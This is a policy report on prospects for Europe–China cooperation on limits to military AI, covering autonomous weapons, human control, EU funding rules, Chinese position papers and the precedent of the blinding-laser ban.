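# Cooperation between Europe and China on limits to military AI

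## What military AI is and who acts for Europe and China

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from ordering spare parts and sorting intelligence to choosing what to bomb. Governments have argued at the United Nations for more than a decade about limits on one part of it, weapons that pick their own targets. Both China and the European states take part in those talks. The two sides are not allies, and the European Council (2023), which brings together the heads of state or government of European Union (EU) countries, described China as "simultaneously a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival". Whether Europe can agree limits with China without giving up its own commitments on human control, the laws of war and human rights depends largely on which use of AI the limits cover, what kind of agreement the two sides choose, and who has the authority to sign it.

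### Three uses of AI in war

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Its definition also covers close-in defence guns that fire on incoming missiles automatically, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a sensor matches something below to a stored profile, such as the heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. Armies mostly limit today's systems to attacking missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and an operator can usually call off the attack. The ICRC worries that these limits are loosening as armies add AI, build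 swarms and widen the range of targets.

An AI decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human, who formally decides. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe software that builds target lists by correlation. If a person's daily habits resemble those of people already under suspicion, the software can nominate that person as a target too. According to the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), such systems are a full part of current armed conflicts, mostly in the planning and targeting that come before any shot is fired.

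An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software harms nobody until a human believes the output and acts on it. It is unclear how much protection that human provides. Blanchard and Bruun point to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, which can lead officers to approve recommendations passively. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the standard of civilian protection could fall as states substitute probabilities for legal assessment. The ICRC does not want armies to give up these tools, however, and said in a submission to the UN that well-designed and well-used decision support may reduce civilian harm.

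Whether a weapon is autonomous can depend on a setting. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would apply to a Patriot battery only in auto-fire mode.

Nuclear command is the system of sensors, communications and people through which a leader learns of an attack and orders a response. AI could help by searching satellite and radar data for signs of a missile launch. But if a warning of a nuclear strike is false, the leader may have only minutes to find that out. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, will make any decision to use nuclear weapons (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace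 and security*, in SIPRI's yearbook).

### What the laws of war require

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* explains that international humanitarian law, or the laws of war, applies to AI as it does to any other means of fighting. The law requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. They must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. They must also take precautions, such as checking what a target is before they fire. In the ICRC's reading, these duties fall on the humans who use a system, not on the system itself.

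That reading creates a practical difficulty for autonomous weapons. A gunner who fires at a particular tank can judge that tank, but a commander who activates an autonomous weapon does not know what will trigger it, or exactly when and where, and so has to judge in advance every strike it might make across the whole area and period in which it is active. The ICRC argues that a commander can do this only under tight constraints, and that the kind of target matters most. A warship remains a military objective from one hour to the next, whereas a farmhouse becomes one only in certain circumstances, such as while fighters are using it, and a soldier gains protection on surrendering. The ICRC regards using an autonomous weapon as little better than firing blind if the user cannot understand or predict its behaviour at all, as may happen with machine learning.

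Based on this analysis, the ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrict all others by type of target, duration, area and degree of supervision. Diplomats call this a two-tier approach. Support for it is growing, according to Bruun and colleagues, but governments still disagree about which weapons should be banned. They also disagree about human control, meaning people's ability to understand, direct and stop a use of force. Austria holds that existing law already implies such control, while the United States treats it as useful guidance on how to comply with that law.

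### Treaties, declarations and smaller steps

Agreements on weapons differ in what they oblige a government to do. A treaty legally binds the states that join it. A political declaration is a public promise, and a government that breaks it damages only its reputation. Confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, require even less. They reduce misunderstanding without limiting any weapons.

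The main forum for a treaty on autonomous weapons has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which 128 states decide on rules for particular weapons by consensus, so a single government can block a result. Experts met there from 2024 to 2026 with a mandate to draft elements of an "instrument". The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding, and the Geneva meeting of November 2026 did not settle the question. The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023. Guterres has encouraged states to work out confidence-building measures for AI within their own regions.

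Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. Even a binding treaty may not provide for it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, has no inspection system. Verification is unusually difficult for AI because, as Blanchard and Bruun find, what a system does can depend more on its configuration, rules of engagement and chain of command than on its intrinsic properties. An inspector can count Patriot launchers but cannot tell from the count which mode the crews will choose in a war. A pledge to keep a human in charge of each strike would be at least as hard to check from outside. A hotline is easier to check because a state can call and see whether anyone answers, which is one reason modest measures attract people who doubt that a treaty would hold.

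### Who acts for Europe

No single body can sign a weapons agreement for all of Europe. The EU has 27 member states, and its foreign policy generally requires unanimity, so one government can prevent a common position. Member states also remain responsible for their own defence. The EU can speak as an observer in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but its members hold the seats and would take on any obligations. France, an EU member, and the United Kingdom, which left in 2020, have nuclear weapons, so their governments would have to make any promise about AI in nuclear command.

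All EU members except Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta also belong to NATO, the military alliance with the United States. They plan and train with American forces, so any limit they agreed with China would have to fit the way the alliance fights. In April 2025, NATO announced that it had acquired its own AI-enabled warfighting system.

European governments do not always agree on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues record that Austria sponsored the UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on the subject, while Poland and China abstained. Three months earlier, 42 states had said they were ready to move towards negotiating an instrument within the CCW. They included 15 of the EU's 27 members, among them France and Germany. Poland, the three Baltic states and the United Kingdom did not join them.

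The EU does have a common formula for dealing with China, which dates from March 2019. The European Commission's *EU-China* (2019), written jointly with the EU's foreign policy chief, called China a cooperation partner where aims align, a negotiating partner where the two must balance interests, an economic competitor in technology, and a systemic rival that promotes other models of government. Leaders later shortened these four parts to three. According to Brookings' *How should Europe position itself for systemic rivalry with China*, Europeans hoped that a more nuanced policy would bring all the member states into line behind it. The Commission warned that neither the EU nor any member could achieve its aims with China without full unity.

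The EU's formula treats China as a partner, competitor and rival "in different policy areas". This works tolerably well when issues can be separated, as with climate policy and industrial subsidies, but military AI involves all three roles. Preventing an accidental war requires cooperation, Europe and China compete over chips and models, and the question of what a state may do to people with this technology is central to their rivalry. In 2019 the European Commission undertook to deepen engagement with China on peace and security, citing cooperation on the Iran nuclear deal. On the same page, it called China's plan to have the world's most technologically advanced armed forces by 2050 a security issue for the EU. It also recommended using links between policy areas to gain leverage, so talks about weapons could come to involve other issues.

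Chinese officials have often criticised the formula as contradictory, as the Brussels think tank Bruegel notes. The complaint still has fresh material. In October 2026 the two sides reached a 16-point consensus on trade, investment and export controls, and within a week news agencies reported that EU leaders would ask for new trade defences against China. Liu (2026), in *EU's 'talk-while-fighting' approach on China trade 'counterproductive'*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts who saw this as undermining the deal. Seen from Brussels, it is roughly what the formula prescribes. The EU's foreign ministers concluded in an earlier review, described in the EEAS's *How to deal with China*, that they had no viable alternative to treating China as all three things at once, though they wanted to adjust the weights. (The EEAS, or European External Action Service, is the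 EU's diplomatic corps.)

### Who decides in China

In China, the Communist Party's top leadership sets policy. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the party's army and answers to the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, who is also the party's general secretary and the country's president. The foreign ministry sends diplomats to negotiate in Geneva and New York, but it does not command the PLA. Wording they accept will change what the PLA builds only if the party leadership wants it to, and foreigners have little means of finding out whether it does. However, no coalition partner or opposition party could undo a decision by the leadership.

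The mismatch was visible at the annual EU–China consultations on security and defence in March 2026, where, according to the EEAS's *Security and Defence* (2026), a civilian EEAS official met Major General Guo Hongtao, deputy head of the Chinese military's office for international cooperation. Guo represented one army, while the EEAS official represented 27 governments that each have their own.

### The case for engaging and the case against

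Those who favour engagement argue first from the risk of accidents. Two autonomous systems that meet at sea could react to each other faster than any officer can intervene, and the ICRC lists unforeseen interactions with enemy systems among the dangers of these weapons. Bruun and colleagues report that governments that sent their views to Guterres in 2025 named shorter decision times, miscalculation and unintended escalation as risks. A state can fear these risks without trusting the other side or sharing its values, so an agreement could rest on self-interest. Shea (2026), in *The EU-China relationship*, a paper for the think tank Friends of Europe, includes AI safety and norms among the subjects for joint work, and argues that refusing to talk would not improve human rights in China. Tzogopoulos and Ding (2026), in *China-EU relations in 2026*, a commentary on a Chinese state website, call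 dialogue "no longer optional", though they mean the relationship as a whole rather than weapons. The argument from accidents is probably weaker for Europe than for the United States, whose forces meet the PLA far more often. It still applies to the European warships that sail through the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait, and to anyone a war there would affect.

Opponents doubt that Europe would get commitments it could verify. China has publicly refused to accept a binding arbitration ruling on its claims in the South China Sea, so they see little reason to rely on its promises about software that no outsider can inspect. Even Shea, who wants more dialogue, says that Chinese leaders tend to discuss international rules in very general terms and that the EU needs to get specific commitments from Beijing. Opponents also worry about giving away technology. To discuss how to make a military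 system safe, engineers have to explain how they test it and why it fails. That knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, and it can make the other side's weapons more reliable. The European Commission was already complaining in 2019 that China made foreign companies hand over key technologies as a condition of entering its market. Finally, opponents argue that a joint statement would let Beijing appear to be a responsible military power while the disputes that made it a "systemic rival" continue. The Commission wrote in the same 2019 document that human rights were deteriorating in Xinjiang, the region in western China that is home to the Uyghurs, and in March 2026 the EEAS told the Chinese delegation that China's position on Russia's war against Ukraine was still affecting the relationship.

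## What Europe and China have each promised on military AI

European institutions have written a great deal about keeping people in control of weapons. Their strongest statements are in non-binding resolutions, and their binding rules mostly cover what the EU budget may fund. China's statements are shorter and more alike, and most of them are advice to all countries rather than commitments about the PLA. How far a deal would require Europe to compromise its principles depends on which of these statements oblige anyone to act, and whether the two sides mean the same thing by the same words.

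### The European Parliament's two resolutions

The European Parliament, the EU's directly elected chamber, has gone furthest. Its *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) passed by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Members wanted EU governments to agree a common position that would keep the selection and attack of targets under "meaningful human control". They also demanded negotiations on a treaty banning weapons that lack such control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in *Heed the European Parliament's Call*, urged governments to start those negotiations at once. Members noted that EU forces operated no such weapons, so a ban would not have required those forces to give any up.

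Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, had addressed the chamber the day before. The EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* reports her position that international humanitarian law and human rights law apply to all weapons. She also said that humans must make the decisions about lethal force, control the lethal weapons they use and remain accountable for life and death. She named the CCW as the right forum and did not want policy to hamper civilian research.

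The Parliament passed a second resolution in January 2021, by 364 votes to 274 with 52 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial intelligence*. The resolution also covered courts, hospitals, facial recognition and self-driving cars, so the smaller majority is weak evidence that members had changed their minds about weapons. Members wanted a human to have the means "to correct, halt or disable" a military AI system at all times, and they wanted to be able to identify the person responsible for each decision. The legal commentary *European Parliament's Report on Artificial Intelligence* quotes their request that Mogherini's successor prepare global negotiations on "an AI arms control regime".

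The two resolutions are not fully consistent. In 2018 the Parliament defined lethal autonomous weapons as weapons without meaningful human control. In 2021 it repeated its call for a ban, but added that such weapons should be a last resort and would be lawful only under strict human control. Under the 2018 definition, a weapon under strict human control is not a lethal autonomous weapon. Members probably used the term for both weapons that nobody controls, which they wanted to ban, and weapons that can attack by themselves under supervision, which they were prepared to tolerate.

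Neither resolution is legally binding. The Parliament can make requests on foreign and defence policy, but governments decide, and in 2021 members were still asking for the common position they had wanted by November 2018. Many European governments have since adopted a looser position. In August 2025 eleven of them, including France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, submitted a paper on the human role in the use of force to the UN talks. Bruun and colleagues cite it as an example of the view that the human involvement the law requires depends on the context of use. Under this view, a ship's crew defending itself against missiles might need much less control over each shot than a unit fighting in a town.

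### A limit on what the EU may fund

The Parliament has more power over budgets, and it announced in 2018 that it would seek a limit on autonomous weapons in the European Defence Fund. The fund pays companies and research institutes from several countries to develop military technology together. It has €9.45 billion for 2021 to 2027, a third of it for research and the rest for development.

Under Article 10(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the European Defence Fund may not pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons that lack "the possibility for meaningful human control" over choosing and attacking targets when those targets are people. The fund may still support "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes". Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, a policy note for the disarmament group Article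 36, calls the regulation the first legally binding act at international level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

The clause is binding but narrow. It concerns strikes against humans, so the fund could support a munition that finds radars by itself. A munition that finds tanks is a harder case, because tanks have crews and the regulation does not settle whether hitting one is a strike against humans. The word "possibility" also leaves room for funding. A drone that has both manual and automatic modes, as the Patriot missile system does, offers the possibility of control, so on a literal reading it would qualify. The exception for defensive countermeasures could apply to a gun that guards a base and fires on approaching infantry, if its makers can present it as one.

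The clause also applies only when the European Commission awards the money. The fund does not pay for production, the EU does not own the weapons that come out of a development project, and the regulation leaves arms exports to national governments. Article 10(6) would not stop an army from later removing the need for an operator's approval with a software update.

Enforcement begins with an ethics self-assessment that each consortium writes. The Commission uses it to screen proposals before signing a funding agreement. If a proposal raises serious issues, the Commission can order a fuller assessment with help from independent experts, and it must reject proposals it finds ethically unacceptable. ENAAT (2025), a network of European groups that campaign against the arms trade, describes the self-assessments as basically "a box-ticking exercise". It also finds it telling that the 2021 round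 excluded no company under the EU's general financial rules, but this is weak evidence, since perhaps no company deserved exclusion. The complaint about secrecy is harder to dismiss, because the European ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, and several members of the European Parliament have also made it.

The fund also supports autonomy for purposes other than attack. In its 2025 calls for proposals, the European Commission earmarked €10 million for research on autonomous triage and evacuation.

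The EU changed the wording when it set up a second scheme, the European Defence Industry Programme. The programme has €1.5 billion until the end of 2027, including €300 million for Ukraine's arms industry, and mainly helps factories expand and governments buy together. The final text, issued by the Council of the EU in November 2025, rules out money for lethal autonomous systems that operate outside "a responsible chain of human command and control". It also rules out money for systems that no one could use in compliance with international humanitarian law.

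This wording is broader than the Defence Fund's because it covers production and purchasing and is not limited to strikes against humans. It is arguably weaker on control. If an officer orders the launch of a weapon that then selects its own targets, the weapon has arguably stayed within the chain of command even though nobody controlled the selection.

The EU's largest defence funding scheme has no such clause. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1106* (2025), known as SAFE, lets the EU lend member states up to €150 billion for joint arms purchases, about sixteen times the budget of the Defence Fund. The eligible categories include drones of every size and artificial intelligence. Only a line in the preamble mentions prohibited weapons. It leaves existing international law as it is, and no treaty yet prohibits autonomous weapons as such.

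The regulation is much more exact about supply chains. Parts from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few closely associated countries may make up at most 35% of the cost of a product's components. For larger drones and AI, a government that borrows under SAFE must also show that the contractor is free to alter the design without a foreign government's permission. It does not have to show who picks a drone's targets.

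### Where the civilian AI laws stop

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and requires testing, documentation and human oversight for others it classes as high-risk. But Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a ministry or a private company.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* gives the official reasons. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, and the drafters considered public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. They also dealt with systems that cross the line:

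- A military system that someone later uses for a civilian purpose, even temporarily, comes under the Act.
- A civilian system that an army takes over falls outside the Act for that use, whether or not the army modifies it.
- A system sold for both purposes comes under the Act, so its provider has to comply, but the armed forces that use it do not.

Finabel (2026), a research centre that works for European armies, notes that dual-use AI remains within the Act's scope. For example, a company that sells software for recognising people in video to both airports and an army must meet the Act's requirements because of the airports. The Act does not cover the army's use of the same software to look for people to kill. Some civilian testing standards may still spread to military products, since few companies will want to build everything twice. Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers,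 records that negotiators settled the exclusion in the last stage of talks on the Act. It also published an analysis arguing that courts will struggle to separate national security, which the Act excludes, from ordinary public security, which it covers.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence obliges parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence. The organisation's 1949 statute also places defence outside its remit, so the treaty could hardly have covered armed forces.

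European diplomats cannot offer China their civilian AI rules as a model for military AI, because those rules exclude military uses. European soldiers still have to obey the laws of war. One of the most useful duties in those laws comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which requires parties that study, develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. All EU members and China are parties to the protocol. This duty is probably the most concrete legal obligation about new weapons that the two sides already share, though neither has to publish the results.

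### What European armies are buying

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed what European governments want from these weapons. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can find its target without the link is much harder to stop. In February 2025 the German company Helsing announced it would build 6,000 HX-2 strike drones for Ukraine, in addition to 4,000 of an earlier model. Helsing says the HX-2 can search for, re-identify and attack targets without a continuous data connection, while a human operator stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions.

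An operator in the loop approves each attack, whereas an operator on the loop watches and can intervene. If jamming cuts the link, the operator can do neither, and the only human control left is what the operator decided before losing contact, such as which vehicle to hit or which area to search. European governments can call that context-appropriate control, and it would be acceptable under the ICRC's analysis if target, time and place were tightly limited. It is much less clear that it meets the Parliament's 2021 standard, which requires that a human be able to halt the system at all times.

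Germany has since begun to equip its own army in the same way, and in February 2026 its parliament's budget committee approved first orders of loitering munitions from Helsing and a second German company, Stark. The United Kingdom is investing more in targeting software. In 2025 its government promised over £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", meant to link sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027 so that a ship or satellite can find a target for an aircraft or drone to attack. Like NATO's new AI-enabled system, the web is mainly decision support, and none of the EU's funding clauses on autonomous weapons would apply to it.

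The EU is also opening its civilian programmes to defence. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) amended several of them to encourage defence investment. It also sets a goal for AI gigafactories, the large computing centres that the EU plans to build, to become key infrastructure for AI in defence technologies.

None of these purchases breaks a European promise outright, partly because the promises are so narrow, but they do make it harder for Europe to agree to some future limits. In 2018 European armies could have accepted a ban without giving up any weapons they owned. Today a strict requirement of human control at every moment would affect weapons that Germany is buying and Ukraine is firing. Governments have also shown that they will revise older commitments when they feel threatened, as five EU members did when they left the treaty banning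 anti-personnel mines.

### What China asks of all countries

China's fullest text on military AI is still the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which China submitted to the CCW. The ministry calls on countries to be prudent, not to seek "absolute military advantage", and never to use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. It also says that new weapons must comply with international humanitarian law, that humans bear final responsibility, and that operators need training. Countries should, it adds, avoid the premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences.

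The ministry says that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that countries must make efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time". This is close to what the European Parliament had adopted eleven months earlier. Taken literally, it is stricter than current European practice, since nobody can suspend a drone whose link is down. But countries are only required to make efforts, and the ministry does not define which weapon systems are relevant. It also placed the sentence under technological security, next to reliability and data protection, and dealt with law and ethics under a separate heading. It therefore presents human control as a property that engineers build into a machine, whereas the European funding clause treats it as something a person exercises over the choice of whom to attack.

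Two other passages show what China wants in return. The ministry calls on countries to observe "national or regional ethical norms", which would let each government decide which ethical rules apply. It also opposes "overstretching the notion of national security" and wants countries to remove barriers in science and technology. European and American export controls are an obvious target.

Nearly everything in the paper is phrased as a recommendation to "countries". The ministry does not describe what the PLA does or announce that the PLA will stop doing anything, so other governments have nothing to check. The Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, an Indian commentary, concludes that Beijing wanted to present itself as a responsible international player. That is plausible, though governments usually hope to look good when they publish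 position papers. The European Parliament's resolutions had no more legal force than the ministry's paper.

Later Chinese texts mostly restate this one, with some shifts. In its 2022 working paper on autonomous weapons, China (2022) repeated that military AI must comply with international humanitarian law, and added that countries should balance "legitimate defense development and humanitarian concerns". The laws of war do contain a balance, the rule of proportionality, but it concerns particular attacks. China's sentence weighs humanitarian concerns against the development of weapons in general, which is a looser exercise and could excuse more. (The same paper has China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, on which the Geneva talks have spent much time.)

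The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, is mostly about civilian AI. On military AI, it calls on all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible in research, development and use.

*Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs to the UN secretary-general, goes further. It now places human control and human responsibility under a "people-centered approach", and adds that military AI should "respect and protect human dignity and human rights". It also proposes a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk. Each country would write its own laws "based on their national conditions". A European diplomat could accept most of these statements, but Beijing and Brussels might not apply "human rights" to the same cases.

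In November 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a white paper on arms control, disarmament and nonproliferation. It lists AI, along with outer space and cyberspace, as a new field that needs international rules. The white paper carries more authority than a ministry's submission because it states the position of the whole government, but on military AI it repeats established themes.

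The most informative recent statement came in February 2026 from Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, at an international summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* gives an English version of the ministry's account. Unusually, Li spoke about China's own conduct, saying it would "advance military intelligentization", refrain from an AI arms race with other countries and "maintain policy transparency". He linked the first to global military trends, China's security needs and the requirements of its armed forces. All three considerations can be interpreted broadly, and so can the promise about an arms race, since a government can always describe its own programme as catching up.

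### Intelligentised warfare and what the PLA buys

"Intelligentisation" is the PLA's own term. Its theorists describe a progression from mechanised war, fought with engines and armour, to "informatised" war, fought through networks, and then to "intelligentised" war, in which AI speeds up reconnaissance, command and attack. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". In 2022 Xi told the Communist Party's congress that China would develop unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities faster. The US Department of Defense, in its yearly reports on the Chinese military, describes a PLA concept called multi-domain precision warfare. The PLA would use big data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's network of sensors, bases and weapons, and strike them quickly from several directions. The department's budget depends partly on the Chinese threat, but its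 account agrees with what the Chinese leadership has called for in public.

The doctrine does not contradict the foreign ministry's papers, since an army can use a great deal of AI and still keep people in charge of attacks. But the two are in tension because the point of intelligentised warfare is to decide faster than the enemy, and every human approval takes time. European armies that build targeting webs face the same pressure to decide quickly.

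Procurement records offer some evidence of what the PLA does. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between April and November 2020. The largest group of contracts was for autonomous vehicles, and others were for intelligence, maintenance, electronic warfare and target recognition. The study estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

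In the CSET report *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, and counted 1,560 organisations that had won at least one. Large state-owned arms companies were prominent, but so were universities and young private firms. Any limit on Chinese military AI would therefore have to work in companies that also serve civilian customers, as would any limit in Europe.

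These studies show broad demand but little about human control. Public notices omit secret purchases, which probably include the most sensitive weapons. A contract for target recognition does not show whether an officer must approve what the software finds, and a purchase does not prove that the equipment works. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, also for CSET, Bresnick (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found defence experts worried about data, networks and whether commanders could trust AI. An army that distrusts AI has its own reasons to keep people in charge of it, and for Europe those reasons may be a better basis for agreement than the foreign ministry's appeals to common values.

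China's leadership may not let an agreement restrict the PLA very much. Meier and Staack's *Focused Multilateralism*, which draws on two week-long visits to Beijing by German arms control experts, concludes that China is not ready to limit capabilities it considers necessary for competing with the United States. The PLA itself describes AI as one of these capabilities. Meier and Staack still recommend talking to China, with specific proposals, and suggest that China could start by explaining the reasons for its policies without revealing numbers or locations.

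### The same words compared

| | European texts | Chinese texts | What the words can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human control** | Humans decide on lethal force. The Defence Fund requires at least the possibility of control over selecting and attacking people. Many governments now say the degree depends on context. | "Relevant" weapons must be under human control, with efforts to let people suspend them at any time. | In Europe, mainly a person's decision about a target. In China's papers, possibly no more than a working off switch. |
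| **Applicable law** | Humanitarian law and human rights law apply to all weapons. | Humanitarian law and "other applicable" law apply. Countries should balance humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence development. | Both accept the laws of war. China's balance could turn a legal duty into one consideration among several. |
| **Weapons review** | Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review of every new weapon. | The same article binds China. Its papers also propose testing by level of risk. | A legal review asks whether an army may use a weapon, a technical test whether the weapon works. One can pass without the other. |
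| **Transparency** | Ethics checks in the Defence Fund should be "as transparent as possible". No general duty to publish weapons reviews. | A promise to "maintain policy transparency". | For China, explaining intentions. European critics want to see decisions and evidence, which their own governments often withhold. |

Europe and China differ most on human control and least on weapons review, where the same treaty article binds both. Europe is also weak on transparency. A European government that demanded to see the PLA's test results would have to consider whether it would share its own.

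### Commitments against which to test a deal

Some European commitments are firm enough to serve as a test for any agreement with China. An agreement fails if it holds a European government to less than one of these commitments requires, or has that government endorse an interpretation that would release it from one. An agreement can leave a subject out and still pass. For example, a hotline can be worth having even if the agreement that sets it up doesn't mention proportionality. The list of commitments excludes transparency, because European governments have not promised enough of it themselves, and the EU's restrictions on selling arms to China, because they are a separate matter of policy.

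1. **Human decision.** People make the decisions about lethal force and control the weapons they use. An off switch alone is not enough. (The EU's position of 2018; in part, the Defence Fund's binding clause.)
2. **The law in full.** Humanitarian law and human rights law apply to every weapon, and military need does not suspend them except where the law itself says so. (Binding through treaties; restated in the EU's position of 2018.)
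3. **Accountability.** It must be possible to identify a human who answers for an attack. (The EU's position of 2018 and the Parliament's resolution of 2021.)
4. **Legal review.** Governments examine new weapons for legality before they use them, and a technical safety test does not replace that examination. (Binding on both sides through Additional Protocol I.)
5. **Freedom to go further.** European states remain free to seek a two-tier treaty on autonomous weapons, and to adopt stricter rules of their own in the meantime. (A political aim of the Parliament and of many governments, though not of all.)

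## Earlier weapons treaties: blinding lasers, landmines and chemical weapons

China and the European states have given up weapons together before. In January 1993 they signed a treaty that bans chemical weapons and allows international inspectors into factories. In October 1995 they agreed within the CCW to ban lasers designed to blind people. Most European states signed a ban on anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but China has never joined it. In all three cases, China's decision seems to have depended mainly on how much its army would lose and how much foreigners would see.

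### Sweden, the Red Cross and blinding lasers

A laser aimed at someone's face can silently destroy their sight in a fraction of a second because the eye focuses the beam onto the retina. Binoculars make the injury worse because they gather more of the light (Peters 1996, *Blinding Laser Weapons*). Armies had used other lasers since the 1960s to measure distances, and later to guide bombs, so a ban had to distinguish blinding weapons from lasers used for these purposes.

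Sweden began to argue for a ban on blinding laser weapons in the mid-1970s but found almost no support, according to Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014). Sweden tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), a first-hand account, the ICRC lawyer Doswald-Beck recalls that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction.

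Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of laser engineers, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers to collect evidence. Governments interested in the weapons argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill one. But Peters cites estimates that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of their casualties, and that half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, whereas a soldier with a burned retina never returns.

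In February 1993 France asked for a conference to review the CCW's weak rules on landmines. This gave Sweden its chance to seek a ban on blinding lasers, and it pressed the other governments until they left room on the agenda for a new protocol. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a ban on these lasers, and only the United States opposed any ban.

China had expressed no view, but in spring 1995 Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms company, showed a portable laser called the ZM-87 at an arms fair in South-East Asia. Norinco promised in a leaflet that the laser would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. In Europe, British warships had carried a dazzling laser in the early 1980s, and *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) named Britain, France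 and Germany among the countries doing research on blinding lasers. Doswald-Beck thinks the Chinese and American products helped the campaign, because ministries could no longer treat the problem as distant.

The United States changed its position first. Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes in May 1995, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in support of a ban. Perry found few senior officers who thought deliberate blinding was useful or right. On 1 September the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently, one day after the Army had signed a $16.8 million contract for its rifle laser. It cancelled the programme on 5 October, during the Vienna conference.

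Meanwhile, several governments and the German diplomat who was to chair the laser talks had approached China, and on 26 September the Chinese delegate announced that China was ready to negotiate. China then argued over details, as the other states did. When Germany suggested a ban on ordering soldiers to blind people, China objected that this was too lax, since a soldier might blind someone without orders. Britain and the United States wanted looser wording because they feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would be charged with war crimes. The conference adopted the ban, Protocol IV of the CCW, on 13 October. The Chinese delegate told the final session that the protocol would reduce the cruelty of war and that every state should ratify it.

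China's reasons for agreeing can only be inferred. Pentagon officials believed that Norinco had developed the ZM-87 for foreign buyers, so the PLA may have had little to lose. Agreeing would not expose Norinco to inspections, and China's main competitor was giving up the same kind of weapon. If China had objected alone, it would have been blamed for blocking a humanitarian rule that almost everyone else wanted.

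### What the laser ban left legal

Protocol IV bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind the unaided eye permanently, even if blinding is only one of their functions. Members may not transfer such weapons to anyone, and must take feasible precautions, including training, to avoid blinding people with their other lasers.

Members of the protocol may still research, build and store blinding lasers. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification. The chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. Austria proposed an article requiring members to consult each other about suspected breaches. India supported it, but the conference ran out of time. The protocol therefore has no inspections or reports of its own, and no procedure for complaints.

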